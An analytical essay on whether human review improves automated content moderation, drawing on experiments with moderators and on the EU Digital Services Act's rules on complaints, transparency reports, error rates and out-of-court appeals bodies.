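Research in other fields gives little reason to assume that a person and a model together will do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, as moderation does. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

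That pattern fits Google's video reviewers, who improved with help from a model whose hints were mostly wrong. It also suggests that having Meta's ordinary reviewers check every decision by its newer language models could make the results worse on average, if Meta is right that the models make fewer mistakes than those reviewers. Review could still help with posts in a dialect that the reviewers understand better than the model does.

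In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by Lai and colleagues, people relied on a model more when it was working with unfamiliar data, even though it performed worse on that data. A reviewer who knows little about a dialect may likewise defer to a classifier that is no better at interpreting it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can defend a system it could not otherwise justify by pointing to the person who checks the results. That person may then take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that their proposed form of oversight works.

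This criticism applies well to the research on harmful memes, where one team called human moderation a requirement without testing whether it corrects the model's mistakes. It is a weaker reason to give up on review. After YouTube sent reviewers home in 2020, removed videos were about twice as likely to be reinstated on appeal, although the company was also removing videos more broadly. Weak review can be better than no review but still a poor reason to adopt a tool. Green's argument is strongest for a government agency that scans people's political posts, because the agency could choose not to scan them, whereas a platform with billions of posts will use software regardless.

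### Few results by group

These experiments provide very little evidence on whether human review helps one group as much as another. Wang and colleagues separated their results by whether a tweet was hateful, Calabrese and colleagues by the type of explanation, and Deodhar and colleagues partly by the type of rule. Barnoy examined the age, gender, education and ethnicity of the users who judged the comments. These traits explained at most about 3% of the variation in whether users sided with the AI or the professionals. None of the studies reports how often reviewers wrongly confirmed flags on one group's posts compared with another's.

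Madras and colleagues compared groups, but they used data on criminal records and health, with simulated human decision-makers. The closest test with real people is by Sap and colleagues, in which crowdworkers called fewer tweets offensive after learning about the tweets' dialect, although they did not see a classifier's verdict.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give reviewers false positives in two dialects, show the classifier's verdict on half of them, and compare how often the reviewers clear the posts. About 80 posts per dialect in each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference between clearing 80% of one dialect's false positives and 60% of the other's, provided the judgements are independent. Smaller differences would need more posts.

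### The strain on reviewers

Reviewing hateful posts also upsets and tires people. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested a tool meant to reduce this strain. Eighty Korean speakers, 11 of whom had some experience as moderators, chose whether to keep or delete 100 comments from Korean news sites, half of them hateful. The participants were split into four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the target of the insult covered, and one saw milder wording in place of the offensive words. The last group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original.

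| | Original | Target covered | Milder wording | Both, can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before, from −24 to 24 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Mood after | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Mood fell sharply and fatigue rose in all four groups after less than half an hour of work, and the tool made no significant difference to mood. Participants who used the tool rated the hateful comments as less severe, and three-quarters of those who saw only the milder wording felt it had protected them. The tool may have made each comment less unpleasant without making the whole task less draining. The experiment can't show whether it would help someone who does this work every day for a year.

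The differences in accuracy and in the share of hateful comments deleted were not statistically significant either. Park and colleagues still emphasise that the groups with milder wording deleted more of the hateful comments. They don't discuss that these groups may also have deleted more of the harmless ones. Exactly half of the comments were harmless, so the false positive rate can be calculated from the average accuracy and the average share of hateful comments deleted. It was about 4% for people who saw the original comments, 7% for those who saw milder wording and 13% for those who could also reveal the original. With only 20 people in each group this could be chance, but a tool that protects reviewers should also be judged by how many harmless comments they delete.

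Hiding the target of a comment from reviewers could affect groups differently. It would stop reviewers from protecting one religion more than another, but also from recognising when someone uses a slur about their own community. The researchers did not test either possibility.

The two groups that saw milder wording also took about 40% longer than the group that saw the originals, partly because they had more to read and click. Tags, by contrast, cut the time Snapchat's moderators took by 7%. A platform that showed its reviewers milder wording would have to hire more of them or give each post less attention to keep its queue from growing.

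## The European Union's rules on human review of moderation decisions

European Union law requires human review of some moderation decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) applies to online services such as social networks and marketplaces, including foreign ones with users in the EU. It doesn't cover a government that scans people's posts itself.

### What the law requires

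Five sets of duties matter most here:

- Article 14: platforms must explain in their terms how they use algorithms and human review. They must enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.
- Articles 15 and 42: platforms must publish regular reports on their automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible rate of error. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give accuracy for each official EU language.
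- Articles 17 and 24: a user whose post or account a platform restricts must receive a statement of reasons, which discloses whether software found the post or took part in the decision. The platform sends a copy without personal data to a public database.
- Article 20: the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge.
- Article 21: the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions do not bind the platform.

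The smallest companies are exempt from several of these duties. Article 16 also requires a platform to promptly tell people who report illegal posts about its decision and how to challenge it. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports covered by KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, more often than on any other duty.

### What counts as human involvement

None of these articles requires a person to look at a post before the platform removes it. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, explains that the DSA requires human involvement only when someone complains. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

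The rule could mean that a person must read every complaint, or that staff supervise the system as a whole and correct it when it goes wrong, while software handles most complaints. Vargas Penagos thinks "supervision" points towards the second reading but leaves room for others. The words "not solely" fit the first reading better, since they apply to the decisions themselves. The law doesn't define "appropriately qualified", set a minimum time per complaint or specify whether reviewers may see the software's result.

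Two trained reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same post. In 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the hanging of public officials, including himself, and Meta's software flagged a news video of the speech 45 times. One reviewer found that the video broke Meta's rules, and another found that it did not. Specialists decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board agreed. If the stricter reviewer had decided alone, Meta would have removed legitimate news despite human review.

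Three narrower EU laws add protections. Platforms that use software against terrorist content must have safeguards, particularly human oversight and verification. When a user complains about a copyright removal, a person must review the removal. Before restricting a news outlet, a platform must give its reasons and normally allow the outlet 24 hours to reply. An activist without a news outlet can usually object only after the restriction takes effect.

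### The data-protection rule

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to go further. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Vargas Penagos argues that the right covers moderation, because posts are personal data and a removal affects the user's contract with the platform.

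In 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what someone else decides. By that reasoning, a moderation decision is still automated if the moderator accepts every flag from a classifier.

But Article 22 allows automated decisions when a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, and Vargas Penagos concludes that the DSA is such a law. Article 22 therefore doesn't guarantee a human check before removal either. Nor does the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but doesn't classify content moderation as high-risk.

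### One removed post, step by step

Suppose a user posts a poster for a march in ten days' time, and a classifier mistakes it for incitement to violence.

| Step | Time limit | Must a person look at the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes the post | None | No |
| Platform sends its reasons | By the date of the removal | No |
| User complains to the platform | At least six months to do so | No |
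| Platform decides the complaint | "Timely", with no number of days | Staff must supervise, but the law doesn't clearly require them to read each post |
| Dispute body decides | 90 days, or 180 if highly complex | In practice yes, if the body receives the post |
| Platform responds to the body's decision | No fixed limit | No |

If the platform rejects the complaint within an hour, the user can go straight to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its decisions took 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). By then the march would have been over for almost eight weeks, so a decision would come too late to help the protest. A three-month wait may be tolerable for a photograph. A photographer in Czechia disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 and won, and Meta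 restored the picture in March 2026. The user can also go to court at any stage, though few people would do that over one post.

### How much software removes alone

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta has cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to 5,900 (Drecksler, 2026).

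The share of removals made by software varies widely between Facebook's rules. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. People therefore still made most of the decisions about threats, although Meta has since begun replacing reviewers with language models.

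### Error rates that are hard to use

Platforms used to publish these reports in different formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first round in a common template, which covers the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiled what eight platforms reported about their automated systems. In this table, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content the system catches.

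| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a poor measure. Its three figures imply that about 1.1% of the content broke the rules, so a system that never flagged anything would also have been about 99% accurate. Its recall of 0.15% is so far from the other platforms' figures that YouTube was probably counting something different.

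Facebook's precision of 96% is also higher than the "more than 90%" that Meta reported for Facebook worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. The worldwide figure includes decisions by people and covers many more languages, which may explain the gap. Alternatively, Meta may have calculated the EU figure from reversals. In the first half of 2025, its main indicator of accuracy was the share of automated decisions that it later reversed. That share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, and subtracting it from 100% gives 95.9%. If Meta calculated precision this way, it counted every wrongful removal that it never reversed as correct.

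### A database that contradicts the reports

The eight platforms sent 630 million statements of reasons to the public database in the second half of 2025. In principle, these should match the platforms' own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, excluding those on ads, but the database contained about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it had supposedly acted on almost every item the day it was posted.

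The database therefore can't provide a reliable figure for the share of removals across platforms that were automated. It also omits the posts, so a researcher can see that a platform removed something as hate speech but can't judge whether it was hateful.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39% from the platforms' reports (*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*). TikTok reversed 46% of the complaints it decided, Snapchat 12%, YouTube 10% and the online shop SHEIN 94%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

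These differences don't show that TikTok makes more than four times as many mistakes as YouTube. Such comparisons can be very misleading, as Meta's figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025 show.

| Rule | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that succeeded | Posts restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
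| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 16.8% | 41% | 6.9% |
| Violence and incitement | 17.6% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All rules | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

(The percentages are approximate, because some complaints concern posts that Meta removed before January.)

Complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often as those about hateful-conduct removals. Meta still restored the same share of removed posts under both rules, because people challenged hateful-conduct removals much more often. Few people challenged cybersecurity removals, and nearly all of them won. The complaints about hateful-conduct removals were either weaker or judged by stricter reviewers.

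The last column isn't an error rate either, because more than 90% of removals drew no complaint. If the error rate in Meta's worldwide audit applies to these removals, nearly 10% of them could be wrong, about three times the share reversed after complaints. Meta also cautions that not every post it restored had been removed in error.

Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. According to Maynard, YouTube did this more than 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, when it decided about 7 million complaints. Spammers may account for most of these suspensions, but YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so its mistakes can also block a person's later complaints.

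### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Very few disputes go beyond the platform to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 submissions to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, though Appeals Centre Europe's figures suggest a more mundane explanation than poor moderation.

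Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. The centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Overall, platforms lost 88% of decisions. In the centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, users won more than three-quarters of decisions, a figure that also includes defaults (TechBuzz Ireland, *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*).

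The reviewed cases point more strongly to under-moderation than to over-moderation. Reviewers disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, but with 45% of decisions to remove posts as hate speech. The second figure comes from 77 cases. Advocacy groups also submitted many of the cases about posts left up and presumably chose clear examples, so neither percentage describes the platforms' ordinary decisions.

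Banned users have gained the least. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in 35% of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the post that had led to the ban. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which led to many of the bans that Meta's users complained about in 2026.

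Even when a user wins, the platform may not carry out the decision. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three anti-hate organisations and knows of only a handful that they carried out. TikTok told the centre that it had followed a decision in favour of a Romanian user it had suspended for hate speech. The centre had found that the user's post did not degrade anyone from a protected group.

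### Figures by language, but not by group

The language requirement is the closest the DSA comes to measuring unequal errors. In Meta's figures for the first half of 2025, the share of automated actions on Facebook posts that Meta later reversed ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 23.1% in Italian, 10.7% in English and 6.0% in Romanian. The rates for all 24 languages are above the overall rate of 4.1%, probably because the overall figure also includes fake accounts and Instagram. The Italian rate may be higher than the Romanian one because more Italian posts are wrongly removed, or because Italian users complain more often or get better reviews.

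A language can also have a low rate and still be seriously neglected. Slovak's rate was 9.8%. But the Slovak organisation digiQ disputed posts that platforms had left up, including attacks on Roma, Muslims and Jews, and Appeals Centre Europe found hate speech in 84% of those it reviewed.

In the first harmonised reports, only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, so their figures for Belgium combine French and Dutch speakers. The law doesn't require figures for Arabic or Turkish, although many people in the EU post in them, so the required figures don't resolve the older question about Facebook's errors in Arabic. The law doesn't require error rates by religion, ethnicity or sexuality either, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data.

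### Records, remedies and nominal review

The DSA has given users reasons for removals, a right to complain and an outside body that can disagree with the platform. The Commission points to almost 50 million reversed decisions. Platforms reversed decisions on appeal before the law existed, so not all of these can be attributed to it, but in 2019 a user's only right to independent review was in court. The reports are useful even when they are poor. Trujillo and colleagues could expose the contradictions only because the law made platforms publish two sets of figures.

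The case that human review can be nominal is also strong. Meta's median time to decide a complaint was 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025. Facebook alone received about six million complaints about removed posts and disabled accounts in those six months, or more than 33,000 a day. Either a large staff or software could work that fast, and Meta's figures don't show how many complaints a person read. Vargas Penagos found that Meta's first DSA reports, from 2023, were also unclear about who decides appeals. Users have since alleged that AI rejected their appeals. Requiring platforms to publish the number of complaints that a person read would help settle the question.

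The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta failed to give users a compliant way to challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The finding is not final, but it suggests that regulators will examine how complaints work in practice, which partly answers Ben Green's criticism that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems.

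The complaint procedure is much less effective when the rule itself is bad. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Appeals Centre Europe takes human rights into account, but it mainly checks whether a decision followed the platform's policies. Under Meta's old ban on calling listed people "shaheed", it might well have upheld the removal of a harmless post. The user could argue in court that the removal violated Article 14's requirement of proportionate enforcement.
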